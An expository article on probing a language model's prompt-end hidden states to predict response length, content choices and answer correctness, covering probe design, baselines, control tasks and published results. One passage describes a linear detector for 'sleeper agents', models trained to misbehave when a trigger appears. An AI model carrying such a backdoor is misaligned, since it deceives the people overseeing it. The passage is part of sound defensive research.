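# Predicting attributes of a language model's response from its hidden states at the end of the prompt

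## What it means to predict a response from its prompt

A large language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before writing the first token, it runs the whole prompt through its network, which produces a large set of numbers called hidden states. Researchers train a small statistical model, called a probe, to predict attributes of the response from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. These attributes include how many tokens the response will have, which animal will appear in a story, and whether the answer to an exam question will be right.

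Predictions of a response's attributes from the hidden states at the end of its prompt often beat chance. This is a little surprising, because a language model is trained only to predict the next token. The model may form something like a plan for the response while it processes the prompt. Alternatively, the hidden states may only encode clues in the prompt, such as a request for a long essay, which usually gets a long essay.

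### From tokens to hidden states

*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* is one of many papers with a compact account of the computation, and *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) gives it in three steps. The model first cuts the text into tokens. It then looks up a fixed vector for each token in a table, the input embedding matrix. After that the vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them:

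h(i, j) = h(i, j−1) + F(h(1, j−1), …, h(i, j−1))

Here h(i, j) is the hidden state of token i after layer j, and F stands for the layer's two main parts, attention and a small feed-forward network. Attention brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward network transforms each position separately. GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, has 28 layers, and each of its hidden states is a list of 4,096 numbers.

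Only positions 1 to i appear on the right-hand side, so a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position. Adding a response to a prompt therefore changes none of the prompt's states. The state at the prompt's last token, the prompt-end state, is complete before any response token exists. The model uses the last-layer version of this state to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the scores (sampling), appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure.

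The prompt-end state has to contain what the model needs for the first token of the response. It need not contain more, because attention can still reach every position of the prompt when the model produces a later token, such as the fiftieth. Researchers have to measure whether the state also carries information about that later token or about the response's total length.

The literature often calls this vector a "prompt embedding" or "prompt representation", and Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, use the term "input embeddings". All of these terms refer to hidden states, not to the word vectors in the model's lookup table. Ashok and May gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions in prompts that all ended with a colon. The colon's lookup-table vector is the same for every question, so it cannot help predict the model's answer. But probes on the colon's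 hidden state after layer 18 of 32 predicted which option the model would pick after writing out an explanation, and they did better than chance on all eight datasets. The earlier layers had moved information about the question into that position. The position of the token also matters. On one of these datasets, probes on tokens from the first quarter of the question did hardly better than random, and performance jumped at the final tokens.

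### Attributes and probes

An attribute of a response y is a value g(y) computed by a fixed rule g, such as counting the tokens in y. Probing means collecting many pairs of a hidden state h from the end of a prompt and the value g(y) for the response that followed, then fitting a function that predicts g(y) from h. The language model's weights don't change during this fitting.

The simplest such function is a linear probe. For an attribute that is a number, its prediction is

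w · h + b

that is, each entry of h times a weight, all added up, plus a constant. With GPT-J's states this makes 4,096 weights and one constant to learn. For an attribute with several classes the probe is

softmax(Wh + b)

where W has one row of weights per class and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name. (Others had fitted classifiers to word vectors a year earlier.) They worked on image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers, placed at many points of a network without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a well-known image network, the probes' error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest point they measured.

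Alain and Bengio explain this by saying that the layers rearrange information into a form that a simple classifier can use, since a later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than the picture itself. The same reasoning applies to prompts and responses. Under greedy decoding, the prompt and the model's weights fully determine the response, so anyone can find g(y) by running the model. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the values in the prompt-end state can already give something close to g(y).

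An MLP probe (for multilayer perceptron) puts a nonlinear step in the middle. With one hidden layer, it predicts a number as

v · ReLU(Uh + a) + c

where U is a matrix of weights, v another list of weights, a and c are constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It can pick up combinations that no weighted sum can. Suppose a response is long exactly when one of two entries of h is high and the other low. A linear probe fails on this, because two high entries and two low entries both mean "short"; an MLP probe with a few hidden units gets it right.

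When an MLP probe succeeds, its extra power makes it hard to tell how much the model had already computed and how much the probe added. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews an experiment by Hewitt and Liang in which the labels were random, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them. The gap between performance on real and on random labels tended to be large for linear probes and small for nonlinear ones.

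For this reason, *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) uses a purely linear probe to predict response length. Merzouk and colleagues argue that such a probe cannot compute its target from weak features. That seems a bit too strong, because a weighted sum can still combine dozens of weak clues, such as the topic of the question or the length of the prompt. Measuring how well these clues predict response length on their own requires a surface baseline, a predictor that uses only features of the prompt's text. Merzouk and colleagues report one for part of their data.

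### From the next few words to whole responses

Early probing studies of language models mostly looked for properties of the input, such as parts of speech, tense and sentence length. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) looked for information about text the model had not yet generated. For example, GPT-J-6B continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The paper tested whether "York" and "City", as well as "New", could be recovered from the single hidden state at "in".

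Their most successful method transplanted the hidden state into a different run of the same model, behind a short prefix trained for the purpose, and let the model continue from there. It predicted the token after the next one with over 48% accuracy. The method also received the tokens in between ("New", when the target was "York"), so the natural comparison is a bigram baseline, which guesses each token from the one before it and reached 20.1%. Linear probes also beat this baseline, but by a smaller margin. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, whereas for the immediate next token it peaked at the last layer.

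The study covers only one model, GPT-J, and at most three tokens beyond the next. It also uses only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, later trained linear probes on general text with newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that uses only token frequency.

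A coarse attribute of a whole response does not depend on any particular word, so it may be readable from the prompt-end hidden states even when the words of a 300-token response are not. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses MLP probes on these states to predict such attributes, which it sorts into three kinds.

*Structure attributes* describe the form of the response. One is length, so for the question "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?", g(y) is the number of tokens in the answer. Another is the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem, counted from markers such as "Step 1:".

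*Content attributes* concern a specific word or choice that appears later in the response. In one task, the prompt gives the first sentence of a story, about a big car named Dependable, and asks for one more sentence that introduces an animal. The model wrote about a chatty parrot, so g(y) is "parrot". In another task, the model has to give a brief explanation before answering a multiple-choice question, and g(y) is the letter it picks.

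*Behaviour attributes* need outside knowledge to label. One model, asked what damage to the median nerve produces, wrote an analysis and settled on "winging of scapula". The right answer is ape thumb, so the label is 0, for incorrect. Dong and colleagues call this attribute "answer confidence", which is misleading because the label records whether the answer was correct, not how sure the model was. Their other example is factual consistency, where the model discusses a statement and then takes a stance. The label is 1 if the model agrees with a true statement or disagrees with a false one. Both labels therefore depend on an answer key as well as y.

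Dong and colleagues add the condition that the attribute should not follow from the next token. For example, if a prompt requests a yes-or-no answer in either French or English, a probe could tell "oui/non" answers from "yes/no" answers simply by detecting the language, which would not be evidence of foresight. They call this a first-token shortcut. To block it, they request an explanation before the answer, and they discard stories in which the animal appears within the first two words. The condition addresses clues in the first token of the response but does not remove clues in the prompt.

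### How to score a probe

For numbers, the most direct measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and truth. If three responses have 100, 200 and 600 tokens and a probe predicts 150, 200 and 500, it is off by 50, 0 and 100, so its mean absolute error is 50 tokens. Whether that is good depends on how well one could predict without seeing the prompt. The constant-median baseline always predicts the median of the dataset, here 200. Its error is about 167 tokens, the lowest that any constant can achieve.

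A correlation can be high even when the predictions are far from the true values. The Pearson correlation is 1 when predictions and true values lie exactly on a rising straight line, and near 0 when they have no linear relation. The Spearman correlation depends only on the order, so it is 1 when the probe ranks all responses correctly. Predictions of 199, 200 and 201 for the three responses above have a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of 0.94, though they are useless as estimates of length.

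A probe that outputs 10, 20 and 60 scores a perfect 1 on both, but its mean absolute error is 270 tokens, far higher than the error from always predicting the median. Dong and colleagues report correlations for length, while Merzouk and colleagues report mean absolute errors, so one set of results can't be converted into the other.

For classes, the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose a probe labels eight stories "fox", six of which contain a fox, and the dataset has twelve fox stories. Its precision is 6/8, its recall is 6/12, and its F1 is 0.6. Dong and colleagues balance their classes, so F1 is about equal to accuracy, and the chance level is 0.25 for four animals, 0.20 for five answer options, and 0.50 for correct against incorrect. In unbalanced data, the baseline for accuracy is higher. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a probe that always predicts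 "correct" is right 90% of the time.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem for two-class attributes. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If a probe gives two correct answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2, it ranks the correct answer higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance level is 0.5 regardless of class balance.

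A high AUROC still needs interpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a linear detector for "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. Using the hidden state at the last prompt token, the detector distinguished prompts with the trigger from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.99. That makes it an excellent alarm, but because the trigger was in the prompt, the detector could have reached this score by recognizing the trigger, without any information about what the model was about to do.

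### Decodable information and used information

An attribute is decodable when a probe predicts it better than a stated baseline. Decodability does not show that the model uses the information to produce its response, although Belinkov says early probing work largely assumed that it did. A state can carry information that no later computation uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports an artificial case in which experimenters added a linguistic property to the training data as random noise, so it could not help with the task, and probes still recovered it from the trained network well above chance. A probe's failure also does not show that the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple to extract it.

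To show that a model uses the information in a hidden state, one has to intervene, for example by replacing the state with one from another run and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Ma and Rui therefore distinguish "planning-compatible" states, from which a probe can read the future word, from "causally active" states, whose replacement redirects the text. In their rhyming experiments, many states were planning-compatible but not causally active.

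Researchers disagree about planning partly because they define it differently. Dong and colleagues say a model exhibits response planning if probes on its prompt states make non-trivial predictions, and they leave the causal question to future work. By that standard, a decodable attribute is planned, provided it does not follow from the next token. Merzouk and colleagues also find that length is decodable, but they do not call this planning because their results do not show that the model uses the estimate.

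## How the data are collected and the probe is trained

Training a probe requires many prompts, the model's response to each, and a label for each response that records the attribute. Dong and colleagues built six tasks, one per attribute. Each task combines prompts from two public datasets with a rule g for labelling the responses. A probe can then be trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

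### Six tasks and their labels

| Attribute | Datasets | What the chat prompt asks for | Responses dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | UltraChat, AlpacaEval (user instructions) | whatever the user's instruction asks, nothing added | over 1,000 tokens, or unfinished |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K, MATH (maths problems) | a solution that starts with "Step 1:" | more than 8 steps |
| Story character | TinyStories, ROCStories (short stories) | one sentence that introduces a new animal | no animal, several animals, or an animal in the first two words |
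| Multiple-choice answer | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA (everyday reasoning) | a one-sentence explanation, then a choice | no answer, several answers, or an answer at the start of a sentence |
| Correctness | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge (medical and science exams) | an analysis, then a choice | no choice, or several |
| Factual consistency | CREAK, FEVER (true and false claims) | a one-sentence discussion, then a stance | no explicit stance |

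Two of the dataset names are misleading. The link for "AlpacaEval" leads to the Alpaca instruction set, and both the link and the citation for "MATH" lead to DeepMind's mathematics dataset. Merzouk and colleagues use a different MATH, a collection of competition problems, so the two papers' MATH results may not be comparable.

The main experiments use four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 families) and their base models. Base models only continue text and do not reliably follow instructions, so their prompts include a few worked examples, each closed by an end-of-response marker, and finish with a cue such as "A:". Within a task, all prompts for a given model end the same way, so the probe can't succeed just by recognizing the last token.

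The model writes one response to each prompt by greedy decoding. The researchers store the prompt's hidden states from all layers, then label the response by simple rules. For reasoning steps, they count markers such as "Step 2:", so three calculations under one marker count as one step. For factual consistency, the chat prompt instructs the model to say either that it favours the statement or that it is unsure. "Unsure" apparently counts as disagreement, because the labelling rule covers only agreement and disagreement. If so, an "unsure" response to a false statement is labelled consistent even when the model cannot tell whether the statement is true.

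The filters in the last column make the labels cleaner, but they can only be applied once the response is written. Someone using a probe before the model starts writing can't know whether the response will run past 1,000 tokens or mention two animals. The scores therefore describe only prompts whose responses passed the filters. How much this matters depends on the dataset. Merzouk and colleagues drop responses that reach 1,024 tokens without ending, which removed under 0.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses on GSM8K but 31 to 37.5% on a set of long reasoning problems.

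For stories, Dong and colleagues keep only the four animals that each model mentions most often. This gives every class enough examples, but the animals can differ between models. One model may therefore score higher only because its animals are easier to tell apart.

They also drop responses shorter than 8 tokens, give all models datasets of equal size, and balance the classes so that each label is equally common. Balancing makes the chance level easy to state, but the resulting score doesn't show how well a probe would do in ordinary use. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 70% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, which gives it a score of 0.70 on balanced data. If the model normally gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, the probe flags 70 of the 100 wrong answers, but also 270 of the 900 right ones, so about four in five of its warnings are false. Larger models answer so many questions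 correctly that Dong and colleagues had difficulty assembling balanced data for them, and they left the behaviour attributes out of their comparison of model sizes.

### States from the middle of responses

In the main text, the dataset consists of prompt states and labels. According to the appendix, however, the researchers enlarged it by cutting responses off at random points, several tokens before the key information, such as the animal in a story, the chosen option in a multiple-choice answer, or the end of the response. They ran the model on the prompt plus the truncated response, took the hidden states at the cut, and computed a matching label. Some of the states in the dataset therefore come from after the model has written part of its response.

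This matters a lot for a claim about prompts. A state taken just before the word "parrot" may follow the words "a chatty", and predicting the animal from there is close to ordinary next-token prediction. For reasoning steps, the label seems to be the number of steps left after the cut, because the appendix describes counting "remaining steps". If the length label also covers only what is left, a probe can do well by recognizing how far along the response is.

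An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose four responses have 200, 240, 280 and 320 tokens, and the dataset contains one state from the start of each and one from after token 150, when 50, 90, 130 and 170 tokens remain. A probe that can only distinguish these two positions would predict the average remaining length for each, 260 and 110 tokens. Its predictions would have a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the true values, even though it uses no information about individual prompts.

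Dong and colleagues don't report a score for prompt-end states alone or the share of truncated examples. The closest evidence is their curves of probe accuracy at evenly spaced positions in the response, which cover two of the six attributes, story characters and correctness. Accuracy is high early in the response, falls in the middle and recovers towards the end, so the early states are probably not the weak part of the data for these two attributes. Dong and colleagues have released their code, so someone could compute the missing scores.

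The later paper *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control for position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. The original probes did better than these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen-2.5-7B. A similar control would work on Dong and colleagues' data.

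### Fitting a probe

Dong and colleagues put 60% of the examples in a training set, 20% in a validation set and 20% in a test set. They keep each response and its truncated copies in the same set. Otherwise a probe could be trained on one part of a response and score higher on the test set by recognizing another part.

The next example is also invented. It uses a linear probe because readers can check the arithmetic by hand. Each hidden state has only two entries, h₁ and h₂. Prompts A to D are for training, and E to G are for testing.

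| Prompt | Hidden state | Response length | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | (−1, −1) | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| B (training) | (−1, 1) | 120 | 130 | 10 |
| C (training) | (1, −1) | 200 | 210 | 10 |
| D (training) | (1, 1) | 300 | 290 | 10 |
| E (test) | (0.5, −1) | 150 | 170 | 20 |
| F (test) | (−1, 0.5) | 90 | 110 | 20 |
| G (test) | (1.5, 0.5) | 360 | 310 | 50 |

Fitting means choosing the weights and the constant that make the sum of squared errors on A to D as small as possible. The result is

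predicted length = 80 h₁ + 40 h₂ + 170

The probe's mean absolute error on the test prompts is (20 + 20 + 50)/3 = 30 tokens. The median test length is 150 tokens, and a baseline that always predicts 150 has errors of 0, 60 and 210, or 90 tokens on average. The probe's error is two thirds lower than the baseline's.

Counting the words in each prompt could provide nearly all of the probe's advantage over the median. Suppose E, F and G contain 17, 12 and 30 words, and a crude rule predicts ten response tokens per prompt word. Its predictions are 170, 120 and 300 tokens, with an average error of 37.

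Real hidden states have thousands of entries. A linear probe with 4,096 weights could fit the lengths of A to D exactly even if those lengths were random numbers. A small training error therefore doesn't show that the probe can predict length, so it has to be judged by its error on new prompts.

Dong and colleagues use MLP probes with one hidden layer. They train each probe for 400 passes through the data, with squared error as the loss for numbers and cross-entropy for classes. (Cross-entropy penalizes a probe for giving the true class a low probability.) They try hidden layers from 1 to 1,024 units, doubling each time, on the hidden states of every layer of the language model, which makes 352 combinations per task for a model with 32 layers. For a state with 4,096 entries, the largest probe has about 4.2 million weights, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe that predicts a number.

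They then report "the test scores for the best hyperparameters", averaged over three random seeds. The usual practice is to pick the best combination on the validation set and use the test set only once. They had a validation set, which suggests that they did this, but the wording is ambiguous. If they picked the best of the 352 combinations on the test set, even useless probes would look good. For example, with 200 test examples and two balanced classes, the best of 352 independent probes that guess at random would get about 60% right. The actual probes are far from independent, so the effect would be smaller, but a score slightly above chance would be hard to interpret.

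### Hidden size and linearity

In a separate study, Dong and colleagues vary the probe's hidden size and average performance over the language model's layers. Performance stops improving at around 16 units for structure attributes, 32 for content attributes and 8 for behaviour attributes, and it levels off before 128 units on every dataset. Larger probes sometimes overfit. Dong and colleagues conclude that simple probes can extract the patterns, and that behaviour attributes are the most accessible and content attributes the least.

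The first conclusion seems right, because 8 or 32 units is small. But a small MLP is still an MLP. A probe with one hidden unit computes

v · ReLU(u · h + a) + c

If the constant a is large enough, the value inside the ReLU is positive for every state in the data, so the ReLU changes nothing and the probe is linear. One unit is therefore enough to reproduce any linear probe that predicts a number or chooses between two classes. Four classes require three units, and five classes require four.

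Performance levels off at hidden sizes well above these. This may be because the nonlinearity helps, or because very small ReLU networks are hard to train. A unit that outputs zero for all examples stops learning, and a few spare units reduce this risk. Training linear probes on the same data would distinguish between the two explanations, but the hidden-size study doesn't include them.

The ranking of attributes is even less reliable. The behaviour tasks have two classes, while the content tasks have four or five. A probe needs more units to separate more classes, even if each class is equally easy to decode, so the difference between 8 and 32 units may partly be due to the number of classes.

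Merzouk and colleagues use a single linear layer as the probe, so they have no hidden size to choose. They also don't have to choose a layer of the language model, because they concatenate the states from all layers and give the probe the result. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe has 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 weights, while GSM8K has only 7,473 training prompts. The probe can therefore still memorise its training set, but it cannot model interactions between entries in the states. This makes its success on new prompts better evidence of how the states encode the information than a nonlinear probe's success would be.

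### The first-token shortcut

A probe can succeed through a first-token shortcut when the first token of the response already reveals the attribute, as "oui" reveals that an answer is in French. Dong and colleagues try to prevent this by putting text between the prompt and the attribute, mainly an explanation or analysis before the answer.

This works best for the reasoning-steps task, where the chat prompt instructs the model to begin with "Step 1:". If the model does so, every response starts with the same tokens, whether it has two steps or eight.

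When a question has options, the model can reveal its answer in the explanation before stating the letter. In one of the paper's example responses, a base model asked which amino acid is active at neutral pH begins with "Histidine" and ends with "Therefore A". Option A is histidine, so the first word already reveals the choice. The filters check for an explicit choice of an option and evidently did not remove this response. The attribute in that task is whether the answer is correct, so a probe would still need some information about the right answer. In the multiple-choice task, the attribute is the letter itself, so for a response like this a probe could predict the letter just from information about the first token.

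The problem is subtler for length, where a probe could rely largely on what the hidden state contains about the response's opening. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) compares responses to ordinary prompts with responses to the same prompts under a trivial restriction, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". Under the restriction, the models committed to a different response strategy within the first one to three tokens. An opening such as a heading or a one-line reply may likewise reveal whether a long response is coming.

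One could measure the shortcut directly by training a second predictor on only the first token of each response, perhaps with the prompt's text. If it did as well as the probe on hidden states, the probe's score would not show that those states carry information about the response beyond its first token. Excluding animals from the first two words is a weaker safeguard, because an opening like "Deep in the pond" suggests a frog before the word "frog" appears.

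### Control tasks

A flexible probe may learn the task itself instead of reading an answer that the model has already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe predicts one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb, from a word's hidden state. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

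A linear probe trained on states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The MLP could therefore have got most of its score by memorising words, which can't be seen from its accuracy on the real tags alone.

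Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised the MLP's selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on the real task. The linear probe was still more selective, so the concern remains even at the small sizes where Dong and colleagues' probes level off. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably increase selectivity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which makes it an odd comparison for a task where context matters. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its own probe ranked worst in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests had ranked it best. The probe, which works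 through a prompt to the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This number includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so it is higher for a probe that has to memorise thousands of words.

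Control tasks are harder to apply to prompt-end states than to words. Words recur, so a probe can memorise a word's random tag in training and use it again in the test, but most whole prompts don't. If each prompt gets its own random label, even a very flexible probe will score at chance on new prompts. Merzouk and colleagues train probes on shuffled lengths as a control. This kind of test shows that a score depends on the true pairing of states and labels, but not whether the useful information is a plan or the topic of the question. A closer analogue of Hewitt and Liang's control would give random labels to things that recur across prompts, such as topics or characters' names.

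### Clues in the prompt

A surface baseline measures how well the prompt's length and wording predict the attribute without the hidden states. Merzouk and colleagues used the prompt's length in tokens, characters and words, together with counts for a vocabulary of 5,000 terms, weighted to give common words such as "the" less influence. They fitted a linear model to these features, using the same training and test prompts as for the probe. The features record which words occur but not their order, so the baseline cannot distinguish "explain briefly why this long proof fails" from the same words rearranged.

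Beating such a baseline shows that the hidden states contain more than word counts, but so would the hidden states of any model that understands the prompt. A harder comparison would train the probe on the hidden states of a different model that reads the same prompts but does not write the responses. If those states predicted the responses just as well, the probe's success would be evidence of understanding the prompt, not of the model's own intentions. Merzouk and colleagues cite something close to this for length, a scheduling system in which a small separate model predicts how long another model's response will be.

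Ma and Rui use a different safeguard, a negative control. They ran their probes for future words on rhyming tasks and on 1,200 passages of general text, where they expected no planning. Success on both would have pointed to a general property of hidden states or a flaw in the method. Dong and colleagues don't include a task on which the same probe should fail.

Dong and colleagues rely mainly on cross-dataset tests. They train a probe on one dataset, such as TinyStories, and test it on another, such as ROCStories. The scores fall but stay above the baselines. They take this as a sign that the probe finds "intrinsic" patterns in the model rather than quirks of a dataset. The test rules out some trivial explanations. For example, if every long problem in GSM8K mentioned money, a probe that relied on those mentions would fail on other maths problems.

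But both datasets can contain the same clue. Maths problems with more quantities usually need more steps, and a story set on a farm probably includes a farm animal, whichever dataset they come from. A probe that detects only these clues will also transfer, so transfer shows that the probe has found something general, which could still be one of these clues.

How well a probe appears to transfer also depends on the choice of score. Dong and colleagues measure transfer for length and steps by correlation, so a probe that always predicts half the true length gets a perfect score. Merzouk and colleagues use a much stricter test, which many of their probes fail. They check whether a transferred probe has a lower error than always predicting the new dataset's median.

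Some researchers prefer to avoid trained probes altogether. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compress groups of hidden states into a small set of discrete codes and count how often codes for the prompt occur together with codes for later text. From these counts they estimate the mutual information

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

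where a and b are the two codes and the sum runs over all pairs. It is zero if the codes are independent. If each code has two equally common values and they always match, it is one bit, taking the logarithm to base 2.

This method doesn't require training a probe to predict labels, but the compression is itself a trained network that discards information, so the researchers only interpret differences between measurements within one setting. Clues in the prompt are also still a problem when measuring mutual information. If a prompt about cooking leads to a response about cooking, the codes will share information whether or not the model planned anything.

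### When one prompt has many responses

With greedy decoding, each prompt has one response and one label. Most chatbots sample instead, so the same prompt can get a response of 150 tokens one time and 220 the next. The hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same both times, so it can contain information about which responses are likely, but not about the random draws that come later.

Sampled responses to the same prompt vary, which limits how accurate any prompt-end probe can be. Merzouk and colleagues trained their probes on sampled responses and then measured this limit for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, drawing ten new responses for each of the 1,319 test prompts. On average, a response's length differed by 34.8 tokens from the median of the other nine, and by 30.0 tokens from the median of all ten. The true spread lies between these figures, because the first is slightly inflated by noise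 in the median of nine draws, and the second is too low since each response helps determine the median it is compared with. No probe that reads only the prompt can be expected to have an average error below the true spread.

Dong and colleagues use only greedy responses and defend them as an approximation, arguing that greedy decoding gives the model's most probable output. That is not quite true, since choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable response. Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.6 as the first token and "No" has 0.4. "Yes" has ten equally likely continuations, and "No" has only one. Greedy decoding produces a response that begins with "Yes" and has probability 0.06, while the single "No" response has probability 0.4. A greedy label can therefore describe a response that the model rarely gives when it samples.

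They propose two remedies for future work. One is to sample several responses to each prompt, for example ten, and train the probe to predict the attribute's average. This works for attributes such as length when the responses to a prompt cluster around one value. It works badly when the model sometimes refuses in 20 tokens and sometimes answers in 400. If both are equally likely, the average is 210 tokens, which matches neither length. The length of a single response is also unpredictable, because any guess between 20 and 400 tokens is off by 190 on average.

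The other remedy is to train the probe to predict the whole distribution of labels. For the refusal example, the target would be a 50% chance of about 20 tokens and a 50% chance of about 400. For a story prompt, the animal might be a fox in six of ten sampled responses, an owl in three and a bear in one. No probe could name the animal correctly in more than 60% of those samples, but a good one could still predict the 6:3:1 split. Sampling ten responses per prompt takes ten times as much compute as sampling one, and it gives only a rough estimate of each probability.

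## Predicting response length

Response length is useful to predict, because a server that knows which requests will be short can answer them first.

### Correlations on user instructions

Dong and colleagues predicted response length on UltraChat and AlpacaEval. When training and test prompts came from the same dataset, the probes' predictions for the instruction-tuned models correlated strongly with the true lengths, and most were close to them. For the base models, the correlations were positive but weaker. The paper plots these scores in charts but doesn't print their values.

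The correlations stayed strong when a probe trained on one dataset predicted lengths on the other, and they were again stronger for the instruction-tuned models. However, the predictions became less accurate, which can happen even when the correlation stays strong.

Dong and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a model's planning of structure. Differences between the prompts could also explain the gap. The base models see worked examples before each question, and these may influence response length more than the question does. Instruction-tuned models may also have more regular habits, such as answering every request for advice with a long list. A predictor that sees only the prompt's text could learn such habits too, but the paper doesn't include one. The scores also include states from the middle of responses.

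### Errors at the end of the prompt

Merzouk and colleagues use two linear probes and measure their errors in tokens. The Completion Length Probe predicts the total length of the response from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The Remaining Count Probe predicts how many tokens remain from the hidden state at any token of the response.

The experiments tested three instruction-tuned models on seven datasets. Five contain ordinary questions: GSM8K (school maths), MATH (competition maths), MMLU-Pro (exam questions), OpenThoughts-1k (problems that need long reasoning) and TriviaQA (short factual questions). In the other two, Count and Countdown, the model must count up or down between 0 and a number n, which is at most 300, so the prompt determines the response length.

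The table gives the error of the constant-median baseline, then the error of the Completion Length Probe, and in brackets the probe's error divided by the baseline's.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 58.7 → 42.3 (0.72) | 116.2 → 80.5 (0.69) | 84.8 → 74.9 (0.88) |
| MATH | 166.3 → 115.3 (0.69) | 194.1 → 132.1 (0.68) | 174.7 → 132.3 (0.76) |
| MMLU-Pro | 204.2 → 117.2 (0.57) | 204.8 → 134.9 (0.66) | 196.2 → 131.5 (0.67) |
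| OpenThoughts-1k | 212.2 → 141.7 (0.67) | 272.6 → 199.1 (0.73) | 195.8 → 165.4 (0.84) |
| TriviaQA | 57.9 → 44.2 (0.76) | 160.6 → 110.8 (0.69) | not run |
| Count | 150.2 → 29.7 (0.20) | 147.7 → 31.2 (0.21) | 263.2 → 135.1 (0.51) |
| Countdown | 150.2 → 5.3 (0.04) | 150.6 → 8.4 (0.06) | 265.1 → 35.9 (0.14) |

The probe beats the baseline in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The baseline is strict because it uses the median of the test data itself. On the five datasets of ordinary questions, the ratio of the probe's error to the baseline's ranges from 0.57 to 0.88. A single run with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a ratio of 0.71 on GSM8K, almost the same as Llama-3.1-8B's.

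A probe could achieve the low errors on Count and Countdown by memorising the training prompts. Each task has only 301 possible prompts, and the training and test sets each contain 301 examples, one for every n, so the test prompts seem to be the same as the training prompts.

### A worked case: Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, Merzouk and colleagues report all the numbers one needs to judge the probe:

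| Predictor | Mean error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Constant median | 58.7 |
| Surface baseline (prompt length and word counts) | 50.5 |
| Completion Length Probe | 42.3 |
| Spread of sampled responses to the same prompt | 34.8 |

The last row is the estimated limit that sampling sets for any predictor that sees only the prompt. Such a predictor could therefore improve on the median by at most 58.7 − 34.8 = 23.9 tokens. The probe improves on it by 58.7 − 42.3 = 16.4 tokens, or 69% of that maximum, and the surface baseline by 58.7 − 50.5 = 8.2 tokens, or 34%.

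These shares fall to 57% and 29% with the lower estimate of the spread, 30.0 tokens. Under either estimate, word counts and prompt length together provide half of the probe's improvement. The error is 52.4 tokens with prompt length alone and 52.0 with word counts alone, so the two mostly carry the same information.

The other half could come from something like a plan, or only from a better understanding of the problem, such as how many calculations it needs.

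Merzouk and colleagues report a surface baseline only for this one combination of model and dataset. Others would be useful, especially for Mistral. On GSM8K, the ratio to the median baseline is 0.88 for Mistral's probe and 0.86 for Llama's surface baseline. If surface features predict Mistral's lengths about as well as Llama's, the probe on Mistral's hidden states predicts length no better than those features do.

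### Predictions during the response

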